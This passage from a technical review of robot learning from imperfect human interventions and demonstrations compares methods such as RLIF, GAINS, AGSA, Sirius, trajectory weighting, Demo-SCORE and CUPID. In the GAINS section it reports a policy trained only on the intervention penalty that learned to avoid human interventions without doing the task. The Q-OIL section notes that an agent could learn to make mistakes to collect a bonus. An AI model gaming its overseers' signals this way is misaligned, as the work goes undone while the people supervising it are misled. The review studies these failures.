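Bellman updates carry the penalty back to earlier mistakes. With γ = 0.99, an action 20 steps before the penalised one gets a value of about −0.82 if it makes the takeover inevitable. An action that leads to no takeover has a value of 0, the highest possible. The car can therefore learn to slow down early, even if the driver never demonstrates this.

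Expert Intervention Learning, an earlier method introduced in *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), also used the timing of interventions. It treated the learner's behaviour as good enough whenever the expert let it continue, and an intervention as evidence that the current state was bad. A robot car trained with this method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control. Unlike RLIF, the method also assumed that the expert's recoveries were close to optimal.

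### The model behind RLIF

For simulated tests, Luo and colleagues needed a rule for when a person would step in. Their model separates acting from judging. The person acts by a policy π_exp, which may be poor, but judges the agent by a value function Q_ref, which may be much better. If the agent's policy is π, the probability of an intervention in state s is

β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

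The tolerance δ is how much worse the agent's action must be before the person objects. With β at 0.95, the person overlooks 5% of bad actions and interrupts 5% of acceptable ones. In practice, the researchers used a relative threshold, so the simulated person usually stepped in when the agent's action was worth less than 97% of what the person's own action was worth.

RLIF therefore assumes that bad actions are more likely than good ones to trigger an intervention. Luo and colleagues also assume that neither the policy the person acts by nor the policy they judge by would trigger interventions. Under these assumptions, they prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one. DAgger's limit is the shortfall of the acting policy plus an allowance for tolerated mistakes. RLIF's limit has the same allowance but uses the shortfall of the acting policy or the judging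 policy, whichever is smaller. RLIF's limit is therefore never higher than DAgger's, and it is lower when people judge better than they act.

The allowance can be large. With γ at 0.99, it can reach 100 times δ, so a lenient person weakens both guarantees.

### Good and bad experts

The simulated experts were trained policies of varying quality. The table shows results for spinning a pen and for a two-legged walking robot, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

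| Task | Expert's score | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

RLIF far outperformed the weakest experts, whereas HG-DAgger did worse when the actions it copied were worse. On a third task, the one-legged Hopper, RLIF scored 108 or 109 with every expert.

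Random interventions generally worked less well, as expected if timing matters, but they sometimes worked surprisingly well. This is perhaps because the replay buffer began with 10 to 50 expert recordings, all with zero reward. Random penalties apply only to new experience, so they make the expert recordings look better by comparison.

Luo and colleagues also varied the judge on the walking task, where poor judgement lowered RLIF's score more than poor control of the robot did. When the expert scored 20, RLIF reached 103 with the best judge, 67 with a mediocre one and 34 with a poor one. When the expert scored 110 but the judge was poor, RLIF reached only 79, although those runs varied widely.

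The comparison with HG-DAgger favours RLIF in one respect. RLIF's simulated expert decided when to step in using a value function, which contains information about the task. HG-DAgger's expert stepped in when its action differed enough from the agent's, which is a less reliable sign of whether the agent was making a mistake.

Luo and colleagues then tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. In 20 minutes, the arm learned to insert a peg with 1.5 mm of tolerance, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials. Episodes lasted at most five seconds, so each intervention came within five seconds of the mistake that prompted it.

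### Do people step in at the right moment?

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people time their interventions. They collected 100 videos of a large pretrained robot model failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. Over half of the interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames a second. For the less consistent operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100.

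At ten actions a second, a shift of a third of a second moves RLIF's penalty by about three steps. That should matter little, since Bellman updates pass the penalty back to earlier steps. But a shift of 100 frames is 33 steps, two-thirds of the longest episode in RLIF's robot tests. A penalty that late may fall on a sensible attempt to recover. The study is small, and its operators watched videos rather than supervising a robot. They could remember earlier viewings, but they didn't have to react in time to prevent an accident.

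People may also respond to the agent's recent progress rather than just its latest action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three tasks, then used trained critics to evaluate the moments when they took over. RLIF's model compares the agent's action with the best action, but this comparison came out about the same whether or not the person stepped in. Recent progress did distinguish the two cases, as people tended to take over when the estimated value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had fallen over several steps. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also found that decisions to intervene depend on the preceding movement as well as the current state.

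Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model that predicts when people intervene from the agent's recent progress, and used it to rank six learning algorithms. The ranking exactly matched the one from tests with real people, while the ranking from RLIF's model matched less well. The new model had an advantage because they had tuned it on human data. In the tests with people, which involved four participants and two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted experience. HIL-SERL's approach also failed, so RLIF's intervention penalty wasn't necessarily the cause.

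If a robot is stuck for 20 steps before a person takes over, RLIF directly penalises only the last step. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover, with weaker penalties for earlier steps. It penalises only the first few interventions in each episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success.

### Late interventions in driving

Late takeovers also harm methods that copy corrections, because the recordings show how to get out of trouble but not how to avoid it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* tested this on a simulated humanoid, with a program as the expert and equal amounts of data. HG-DAgger's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

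The paper's remedy is to have people report roughly how late they intervened. After each takeover, they choose one of four levels, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. The algorithm uses these levels to compare stretches of driving. If one supervisor intervened in a stretch, and another who was at least as strict let a different stretch pass, the first stretch was probably worse. A network learns a cost for each action from these comparisons, and the policy learns to avoid high-cost actions while also copying the corrections.

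With human supervisors on a simulated highway, 34% of the resulting policy's runs ended in a collision or another serious driving error, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for Expert Intervention Learning. Expert Intervention Learning did badly because it treated much of the driving before a late takeover as acceptable. The advantage was much smaller at an intersection, with rates of 40%, 45% and 44%, respectively.

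### GAINS: learning the range of outcomes

GAINS keeps RLIF's penalty of −1 before an intervention and adds a reward of 10 for success, so it needs a way to detect success. Its simulated tasks also give −1 for safety violations, such as leaving the permitted workspace. GAINS doesn't estimate how late people intervened. It assumes that interventions are informative overall, even if people would respond differently to the same situation on another occasion.

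An ordinary critic estimates only the average return, which hides this variation. Suppose a slow push always earns 5, while a fast push earns 9 half the time and 1 the other half, when it alarms the operator. Both average 5. GAINS's critic instead estimates the distribution of returns, so it can tell the two pushes apart. It uses two networks, each with 25 outputs that range from the worst outcomes to the best.

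To build a Bellman target, GAINS pools the 50 values for the next action and discards the highest two to limit overestimation. When the agent acts during training, GAINS samples several candidate actions from the policy, averages the bottom 50% or 70% of each action's distribution, depending on the task, and picks the action with the highest average. At 50%, the slow push averages 5 and the fast push 1, so the agent pushes slowly.

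GAINS also changes the critic's loss. The usual version limits the influence of errors larger than 1, which weakens the learning signal from a rare reward of 10. GAINS raises this threshold to 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks. People decided when to intervene, but trained policies supplied the corrections. In pushing three boxes to their targets, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, 44 percentage points more than RLIF and 67 more than HIL-SERL. On two easier tasks, a method that copies actions according to their estimated advantage did about as well as GAINS, probably because the corrections were reliable.

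GAINS also reached over 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes on two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, with people supplying the corrections. RLIF did poorly on the USB task. The researchers suspect that people intervened late or inaccurately because they couldn't see the contact point well.

The researchers removed parts of GAINS on the box-pushing task. Restoring the usual loss reduced success by 30.7 points. Sampling actions from the policy without considering their worst outcomes reduced it by 13.4 points and added 28 safety violations during training. Using an ordinary critic also gave clearly worse results. The largest reported drop therefore came from removing a change that helps the critic learn from rare successes and has little to do with when people intervene. The tests also didn't compare consistent operators with inconsistent ones, so they don't show that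 inconsistent timing limited RLIF's performance.

For these comparisons, Zhang and colleagues gave RLIF the same success reward and safety penalty as GAINS. They also tested the original version, which has only the intervention penalty, on a cabinet-opening task. It did about as well for 3,000 steps, then deteriorated rapidly because it learned to avoid interventions without learning to open the cabinet. A robot can earn the original version's maximum reward by doing nothing if people don't object. Operators could step in at most five times per episode, which may have made interventions easier to avoid.

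### Rewarding the correction

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose Q-OIL, which adds a small bonus to every step under human control. The bonus encourages the agent to explore where people steer it, without assuming that their actions are the best available. Like GAINS, Q-OIL also uses a task reward.

A single critic would also assign the bonus to the mistake that led the person to intervene, so the agent could learn to make mistakes. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics. The task critic, Q_task, ignores the bonus and uses the ordinary Bellman target. The optimistic critic, which trains the actor, uses the target r + b + γQ_task(s',a'), where b is the bonus on a human step and 0 otherwise. Because the last term comes from the task critic, the bonus doesn't propagate to earlier steps. When the researchers trained with a single critic, success fell as they increased the bonus.

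Q-OIL also copies the corrections to a small degree. The researchers used it to improve a pretrained two-armed robot at putting a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. The robot succeeded in 50% of 30 trials, compared with 0% for a version that combined copying with reinforcement learning but had no bonus.

### AGSA: a learned gate

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan remove the need for people to decide when to step in. Their method, AGSA, trains a second agent, the gate, to watch the learner and request help. The person then takes control for a few steps and says whether the request was justified and whether this stretch of control went better than the previous one. The gate's reward combines the judgment of the request with a reward model fitted to the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula.

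The learner gets a reward of −1 for the step before each handover and 0 for its other steps. Training leaves out the person's actions, so clumsy control can't affect the policy directly, although it still determines where the learner resumes. AGSA assumes people can judge accurately afterwards, even if they supervise inattentively and drive poorly.

On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, RLIF scored between 12 and 21 with experts of different quality, while AGSA scored between 83 and 90. On Hopper, their scores were nearly equal. A program answered the two questions using information from the true task reward, so these tests assumed that AGSA would get the accurate judgements it needs.

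Xue and colleagues had real novices, all students, drive a simulated car by keyboard, with random delays and changes of speed added to make control harder. The AGSA policy completed 40% of its test drives, compared with 19% for RLIF. People were involved in 7,900 of AGSA's 20,000 training steps and in all of RLIF's, because RLIF needs constant supervision. Participants also rated AGSA as much less demanding. But AGSA had a higher safety cost per test drive, 5.8 against 3.9, possibly in part because it got further along the route.

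The novices did even worse, reaching 17%, with a method called PVP, which treats human actions as correct. That assumption can work when the task is easy for people. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, used an extended version of PVP to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled one. The critic learns a value of 1 for the person's action and −1 for the action it replaced, and the policy is also trained to copy the person's actions. Training took less than 15 minutes for each of two tasks, avoiding collisions and following a person.

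### Corrections combined with an imperfect reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) let people correct the agent after it has acted. A person watches short recordings and supplies a better action wherever the agent's seems wrong. The agent also receives a proxy reward, which only approximates what its designer wants.

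Their method, ICoPro, first trains the critic on the corrections, using the margin loss from DQfD to rank each corrected action above the alternatives. It then combines this loss with Bellman updates on the proxy reward. In states where nobody has corrected the action, it applies the margin loss to the action with the highest value under an earlier copy of the network. This makes training more stable and reduces the number of corrections needed.

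ICoPro assumes that the person and the reward tend to be wrong in different situations. A correction can then fix behaviour that the reward wrongly encourages, and the reward can outweigh a bad correction. If the driver giving corrections and the designer who wrote the reward both overlook the danger of following too closely, neither signal will fix that behaviour.

With simulated labellers, who corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps, ICoPro scored 62 on the Atari game Boxing. Learning from the proxy reward alone scored 2, and cloning the corrections scored 21. ICoPro still performed well when the researchers replaced up to a quarter of the corrections with random actions. But random errors are the easy case because they are unlikely to coincide with errors in the reward. The Atari labellers had learned from the same reward that served as the proxy, so those tests provide little evidence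 about whether two flawed signals can correct each other.

Tests with human labellers are more relevant, though each used fewer than 500 corrections. In a highway simulation whose proxy reward only penalised crashes, ICoPro crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a policy cloned from the same corrections, and drove slightly faster. In the submarine game Seaquest, the labellers wanted the agent to rescue divers, which the proxy reward didn't properly encourage. The agent rescued an average of 3.2 divers per episode, compared with 1.9 for the simulated labeller, which had trained for 46 times as many steps.

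## Datasets in which poor trajectories outnumber good ones: robomimic and trajectory weighting

An agent can partly make up for bad data by practising the task. Behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, don't include practice, so they depend much more on who made the recordings. Remedies for poor recordings give the better data more weight or remove the worst of it, and differ mainly in how they identify the better data.

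### Robomimic: one task, better and worse teachers

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a collection of demonstrations that has since become a standard benchmark. Most of its simulated tasks have two human datasets, one with 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator and another with 300 from six operators, who gave 50 each. The researchers classed two of the six as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse". The less skilled groups took longer to finish the task.

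The table shows success rates in percent for putting a square nut on a rod and for moving a can between bins. Cloning with memory uses a recurrent network, which bases each action on recent steps as well as the current one. BCQ and CQL are offline reinforcement learning algorithms. BCQ chooses only among actions similar to the recorded ones, and CQL lowers the critic's estimates for untried actions.

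| Data | Demonstrations | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut, one expert | 200 | 79 | 84 | 50 | 5 |
| Nut, all six operators | 300 | 53 | 78 | 14 | 1 |
| Nut, better group | 100 | 59 | 66 | 32 | 1 |
| Nut, worse group | 100 | 22 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Nut, better and worse groups | 200 | 47 | 73 | 15 | 1 |
| Can, one expert | 200 | 95 | 100 | 89 | 38 |
| Can, all six operators | 300 | 86 | 100 | 63 | 22 |

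The six-operator dataset is 50% larger than the expert's, but no method did better with it. Adding the worse group's demonstrations to the better group's also made plain cloning worse at the nut task, but cloning with memory improved from 66% to 73%. Adding the okay group's demonstrations instead raised it to 74%, so the worse group's data helped this method almost as much. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people don't act only on what they see at that moment, which may be why memory helps.

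The offline reinforcement learning results were more surprising, since these algorithms can use rewards to distinguish good actions from bad ones. BCQ did this successfully on data from partly trained robot policies, where it lifted a cube 91% of the time, compared with 65% for cloning. On human data it usually did worse than cloning, possibly because demonstrations contain too few failures for the critic to learn from. To test a simple case, the researchers had one operator record two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the right place and one that threw it out of the bin. BCQ still succeeded only 45% of the time and CQL 6%, while cloning, which had no information about which attempts had failed, reached 64%.

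All these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported its best result. When they instead chose the policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, or took the last one, success fell by 10% to 100% of its best value.

### Bad habits that survive training

A policy can also succeed while copying its teachers' inefficiency. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) measured this on a task in which a robot moves one block with its right arm and then another with its left. The team trained four policies from the same pretrained model, π0.5, each on 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. Every demonstration completed the task, but those with detours had wrist paths 33% longer on average.

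Raising the share of detours from 0% to 80% lengthened the average demonstrated path by 0.215 metres and the trained policy's path by 0.194 metres, so the policy kept about 90% of the extra distance. It kept only about 45% of the extra jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), so training smoothed the motion but preserved the route. The policy also took 29% longer to finish with 80% detours, and 13% longer with 20%. The study covers only one task and one model, so the exact percentages may not apply to others.

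Deleting the demonstrations that look worst doesn't necessarily produce the best policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, compared ways of selecting demonstrations from robomimic's six-operator data to train diffusion policies, a newer kind of imitation policy. One method, DemInf, was the best at keeping demonstrations from the more skilled operators, but policies trained on its selections did no better than those trained on selections by the CUPID method, and sometimes did worse. CUPID estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's success. A version that also considered how consistent the demonstrations were beat selection by robomimic's own skill labels in three of five comparisons. These labels describe the operator rather than the individual demonstration, so they miss a skilled operator's bad attempts and a novice's good ones.

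The effect of deleting data also varied by task. On the nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. For lifting a cube, about 15% of the data was enough. On a harder task, in which two arms pass a hammer between them, training on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations produced a better policy than the published one, which was trained on all of them.

### How a poor majority sets the anchor

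The weakest operators supplied only a third of robomimic's mixed data. In other collections, poor behaviour makes up 90% or more, and offline reinforcement learning then has a particular problem. To limit the harm from overestimated actions, most offline algorithms keep the policy close to the behaviour policy. In effect, they maximise

J(π) − λ E[C(s,a)],

where J(π) is the estimated return of the policy π, C(s,a) measures how far the policy is from a recorded action, and λ sets how much that distance matters. The average is over all the recorded actions, so a poor majority largely decides where "close" is. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, describe such algorithms as anchored to the behaviour policy.

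Suppose a dataset has 100 recordings of one decision. In 90 of them the action was −1 and the return 0, and in the other 10 the action was +1 and the return 1. The average action is −0.8. The critic has correctly learned that the return rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the action goes from −1 to +1. If C is the squared distance and λ is 1, the policy that maximises the formula still chooses −0.55, which is much nearer to the worst action than to the best, even though the critic's estimates are perfect.

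If each recording is instead weighted by exp(return/0.2), a return of 0 gives a weight of 1 and a return of 1 gives a weight of 148, so the ten good recordings make up 94% of the total weight. The average action moves from −0.8 to about +0.89. With the same critic and the same λ, the policy now chooses +1, the best action.

Reweighting can help only if some trajectories are much better than average. Hong and colleagues measure this by the positive-sided variance of the returns, which is the average, over all trajectories, of the squared amount by which each return exceeds the mean, with below-average returns counted as zero excess. If a share p of the trajectories earns 1 and the rest earn 0, this variance is p(1 − p)². It is 0.081 in the example and peaks at 0.148 when a third of the trajectories are good. In their experiments, among datasets with similar average returns, reweighting helped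 more when this variance was higher.

### Weighting whole trajectories

Their simpler method, return weighting, gives trajectory i a weight proportional to exp(Gᵢ/τ), where Gᵢ is its return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The offline algorithm then samples steps from each trajectory in proportion to its weight and needs no other change. These weights maximise the weighted average return plus τ times their entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equal. Without the entropy term, all the weight would go to the best trajectory. The researchers set τ to 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the algorithm.

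Some trajectories have high returns only because they started in an easy position. Suppose one run starts beside the goal, where the average return is 0.95, and gets a return of 1. Another starts far away, where the average is 0.3, and gets 0.6. With τ at 0.2, return weighting gives the first run about seven times the weight of the second, although the second did better for its starting position. Advantage weighting, the second method, corrects for this by replacing the return Gᵢ with Gᵢ − V(s₀), where V(s₀) is the return that a linear regression predicts from the starting state. The first run now scores 0.05 and the second 0.3, so the second gets about 3.5 times the weight of the first.

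Hong and colleagues tested both methods with cloning and three offline algorithms on 62 datasets. Half of these mixed good data (1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the total) with data from random behaviour. On average, 5–10% good data was enough for the weighted algorithms to perform as well as they did with expert data alone.

Advantage weighting can greatly improve cloning, as results on a two-legged walking robot show. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 1, plain cloning scored no more than 0.03, even when half the data came from an expert. With advantage weighting, cloning scored 1.03 when only 5% of the data came from an expert, but 0.02 at 1%, where there was too little good data for weighting to help. Keeping only the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns was much less reliable, and on this robot it scored 0.01 at both 5% and 10% expert data. On ordinary benchmark datasets,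 which contain plenty of good trajectories, weighting improved cloning considerably but made little difference to the offline algorithms.

The theory behind these methods assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If it doesn't, weighting can favour lucky actions over better ones. Hong and colleagues give the example of a choice between an action that always earns 0.6 and a gamble that earns 1 or 0 with equal chance. The first is better on average, but a method that keeps only returns above 0.8 keeps only the gambles that earned 1, so the gamble appears to earn 1 every time. Exponential weighting causes a milder version of the same problem. With τ at 0.2 and equal numbers of each action, the gamble gets 79% of the weight. Subtracting V(s₀) doesn't help, because both actions start from the same state. Both methods seem to tolerate a little randomness, though.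 They still beat uniform sampling in three simple control tasks where random actions replaced 10% of the agent's own.

Weighting also reduces the variety of the data. In the example of 100 recordings, the weighted dataset has about as much statistical information as 11 equally weighted recordings. Hong and colleagues found that raising a dataset's average return improved the policy up to a point and then made it worse, perhaps because the highest-return datasets covered too few states and actions.

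A further limitation matters for human demonstrations in particular. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, a clumsy success and a skilful one have the same return and get the same weight. Return weighting could therefore do nothing about the block-moving robot's detours. (Discounting would separate slow successes from fast ones, but these methods add up rewards without it.)

### Learning a weight for each step

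Trajectory weighting also requires complete trajectories, and a single weight can't separate the good and bad parts of an attempt. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) instead learns a weight w(s,a) for each recorded step. The weight represents a density ratio, which is how common the step would be in a better policy's data divided by how common it is in the actual data. A weight of 3 means the step would be three times as common in the better policy's data.

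Two neural networks learn the weights by maximising

E[w(s,a) r − c₁ (w(s') − w(s,a))²] − c₂ D,

where r is the step's reward, w(s') is the weight of the state it leads to, and D measures how far the reweighted data has moved from the original. If the formula contained only the reward, the weight would pile up on the few steps that earn one. The squared term prevents this by tying the weight of a step to the weight of the state that follows. A policy can't visit the goal often without also taking the steps that lead there, so a high weight at the goal spreads back along the route. The last term, D, stops the networks from putting nearly all the weight on a few rare steps.

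The researchers apply these weights to the offline algorithm's entire training objective. Weighting only the anchor worked less well, possibly because the policy could then exploit the critic's errors in states where the anchor was weak.

They tested the method on 72 mixed datasets from simulated walking robots. When trajectories began in similar states, learned weights beat uniform sampling but not advantage weighting, and initializing the learned weights with advantage weighting generally gave the best results. On datasets 20 times smaller, the learned weights helped CQL most. The learned weights showed the clearest benefit when starting states varied, beating every alternative.

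Advantage weighting did poorly on those datasets even though it includes a correction for lucky starts. The correction needs a good estimate of the average return from each starting state, and trajectories that start in many different places and vary in length don't provide one. The correction is therefore least accurate when starting states vary widely, which is also when it is most needed.

The density-ratio method is not guaranteed to find a better behaviour policy. It enforces the link between successive weights only approximately, and Hong and colleagues leave open how much violations matter. A more practical concern is that both weighting papers ran their main tests on data from trained and random policies, so their results may not carry over to human data. In robomimic, BCQ did well on machine-generated data but failed on human demonstrations.

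### Sirius: using interventions as labels

When every recording ends in success, human interventions can supply the information about quality that the returns lack. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) presents Sirius, a system in which a robot does its job while a person watches and takes over when necessary. The person always rescues the task, so every attempt succeeds. Sirius retrains the policy on the growing dataset by weighted behaviour cloning.

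It divides the data into four classes. Demonstrations keep their natural share of the training data, while the share of interventions is raised to 50%. The 15 robot actions before each intervention get a weight of zero, since the person presumably took over because of them. The robot's other actions make up the rest. The weight of a step is its class's new share divided by its old one.

Suppose the dataset has 10,000 steps, of which 2,000 are demonstrations, 1,000 are interventions, 500 come just before an intervention and 6,500 are other robot steps. The weights are 1 for demonstrations, 5 for interventions, 0 for the steps just before them and 0.46 for the other robot steps, so an intervention step counts almost 11 times as much as one of the other robot steps.

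RLIF would penalise the moment before a takeover, whereas Sirius, which has no critic, doesn't copy the window of actions leading up to it. This makes training more stable, but the window has to be the right length. Liu and colleagues chose 15 actions because their operator took about two seconds to react. If someone takes over three seconds after a mistake, the mistake falls outside the window and the policy copies it as normal robot behaviour. The inconsistent timing in the GAINS study suggests that this could happen.

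The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated and two real tasks, including inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. After three rounds of work and retraining, it beat the best earlier method's success rate by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. The closest competing method also raised the share of interventions to 50% but didn't single out the steps before them. IQL, an offline algorithm that weights the actions it copies by their estimated advantage, did much worse on the same data, even with extra rewards for interventions and penalties for the steps before them. One person supervised each task, and each real-robot result comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

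Removing the special treatment of any class reduced performance. Moving the intervention share above or below 50% also reduced it, because a lower share made too little use of the corrections and a higher one left too little variety.

Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the memory to 500 trajectories, about 15% of the data for one task and 30% for the other. Discarding the trajectories with the fewest interventions worked best. It matched or beat keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. Discarding those with the most interventions did worse, even though it keeps the robot's smoothest runs. Runs with many interventions contain more corrections and a wider range of situations.

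### Prioritised human guidance in driving

Sirius gives every intervention the same weight, however good it is. *Prioritized Experience-Based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, by Jingda Wu and colleagues, uses the critic to separate better interventions from worse ones in simulated driving. It uses the same kind of prioritised replay as DQfD, but gives steps under human control extra priority. This extra priority grows with the difference between the critic's rating of the person's action and its rating of the action the policy would have taken.

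A helpful correction is therefore replayed often at first, then less as the policy comes to perform as well, while a clumsy correction should get little extra replay. However, the priorities are only as reliable as the critic's ratings, which are least reliable early in training, when people intervene most.

### E2HiL: selecting data by its effect on exploration

Even good corrections can do harm if they make the policy settle on one approach too early. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tracks this through the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy chooses among many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. A policy whose entropy collapses stops exploring and may get stuck with the first approach that works.

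E2HiL is an addition to HIL-SERL and similar systems. It estimates how much training on each sample would change the entropy, using the approximation

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a|s), π(a|s) A(s,a)),

where η is the learning rate, Cov is the covariance and A is the advantage, including a bonus for randomness. If the policy already favours an action and the critic rates it highly, training makes the policy favour it even more, and the entropy drops. If the critic rates an unlikely action highly, training spreads the policy out, and the entropy rises.

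When training the actor, E2HiL ignores about 15% of the samples in each batch: those whose estimated effect is below the 5th percentile or above the 90th in magnitude. Samples with the smallest effects contribute little to learning, and those with the largest could cause a sudden collapse. The critic still learns from every sample.

On one robot arm, adding E2HiL to HIL-SERL raised average success over six tasks from 67% to 84% and reduced the share of steps under human control from 59% to 50%. Across all ten tasks in the paper, success rose by 24.9% and interventions fell by 9.3%. On a block-insertion task, neither discarding the same number of samples at random nor using ordinary prioritised replay produced a comparable gain.

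In a simpler task, the robot had to touch a cube that could be in one of two places. With E2HiL, it learned the first position after about 10,000 steps. It was still exploring enough to discover the second at 20,000 steps, and had learned both by 33,000. HIL-SERL alone took longer and needed more help.

Most of the samples that E2HiL removes come from human interventions. On the cube task, interventions had an average effect on entropy about 50 times that of the robot's own exploration. Sirius gives interventions extra weight. The two approaches are compatible, because HIL-SERL already replays corrections far more often than the robot's own steps, and E2HiL keeps most of the corrections. But E2HiL doesn't measure how good a correction was. Deng and colleagues estimate the effect on entropy from actions that the current policy might take in the recorded state, so a skilful correction and a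 clumsy one in the same state could get similar scores.

### Letting the robot's results choose the demonstrations

Some demonstrations are fine for a person but hard for a robot to copy. Someone might pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl and succeed every time, while a robot that tries the same grip often drops it. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, find such demonstrations by letting the robot try. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

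1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy at several points during training and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a small network to predict, from any state in an attempt, whether the attempt will succeed.
4. Apply this network to the demonstrations, discard those with a below-threshold average prediction, and train a new policy on the rest.

The threshold is the network's average prediction over the robot's own attempts. To keep the network from memorising details specific to one version of the policy, the method trains several networks on attempts from different stages of training and keeps the one that best predicts the results of the final stage. Without this check, the average success rate on a simulated nut task fell from 94% to 89%.

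The nut datasets combined one skilled person's demonstrations with successful runs of scripted strategies. A policy trained on everything succeeded 80% of the time. Adding the robot's own successful attempts to the data raised this to 88%, and telling the policy during training which attempts had succeeded raised it to 87%. Demo-SCORE reached 94%, or 92% when its prediction networks had only ten attempts per training stage. On four real tasks, it raised the success rate by an average of almost 30 percentage points. It tended to discard demonstrations in which the robot approached a strawberry from above or gripped a pen by the edge of its cap, though a human reviewer would have had little reason to reject them.

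Demo-SCORE needs a first policy that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. It also narrows the range of states in the data, so Chen and colleagues recommend it for the last stage of training and not for pretraining.

Demo-SCORE's other weakness is that it looks for states that tend to occur in failures, and these may not cause the failures. Agia and colleagues showed this with a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf. The robot was supposed to pull horizontally unless another book lay on top, but in the training data horizontal pulls were more common against a white background. In tests against a white background, it often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and the upper book fell. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute these failures to the presence of the upper book.

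CUPID traces failures back to the demonstrations that contributed to them. It uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a policy would change if one demonstration counted slightly more. For every action in a set of test runs, CUPID estimates whether a given demonstration made that action more likely. The demonstration's score is the sum of these effects, counted as positive in successful runs and negative in failed ones, so a demonstration scores low if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. In the book task, CUPID removed many of the horizontal pulls against a white background, and success rose from 44% to 84%.

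CUPID can also work when every test run fails. In another task, the robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf, and two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin while the rest lifted it. The researchers changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed, which left Demo-SCORE with no successes to learn from. CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the retrained policies succeeded 84–88% of the time. Methods that favoured consistent movements did badly because the sliding demonstrations were more consistent.

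These real-robot results come from 25 test runs per policy. CUPID also requires someone to decide how many demonstrations to remove, and computing the scores takes about as much compute as training the policy. But the selections can be reused for other models, since demonstrations that CUPID chose for a small policy also improved π0, a large pretrained robot model. π0 had not learned from its pretraining to ignore the poor demonstrations.

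## Mistakes credited with a later success: PACT

When a person rescues a failing attempt, the recording ends in success but also contains the mistake that made the rescue necessary. Sirius gives no weight to the steps just before a takeover, which is enough for a policy that only imitates. But a critic also learns from those steps, and its updates can credit the mistake for the later success. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (June 2026) introduces PACT (Preference-calibrated Actor-Critic Training), an extension of HIL-SERL that is meant to find the mistake and remove that credit.

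### How a rescue rewards the mistake before it

Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps, numbered 0 to 99, with a reward of 1 at step 99 and γ at 0.99. At step 50 the robot starts moving the wrong way, and at step 60 a person takes over and completes the task. The return from step t is 0.99^(99 − t), so the robot's first wrong action gets 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61, and the person's first action gets 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68. The return for the mistake is about 90% of the return for the rescue, and it is lower only because the mistake came ten steps earlier.

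The figure of 0.61 is accurate for a robot with a person standing by, but wrong for a robot working alone, which might have earned nothing after the same mistake. The opposite error is also possible. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) notes that if an attempt fails despite a person's help, assigning the outcome to every step blames the person's corrections for the failure.

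### When bootstrapping can avoid the error

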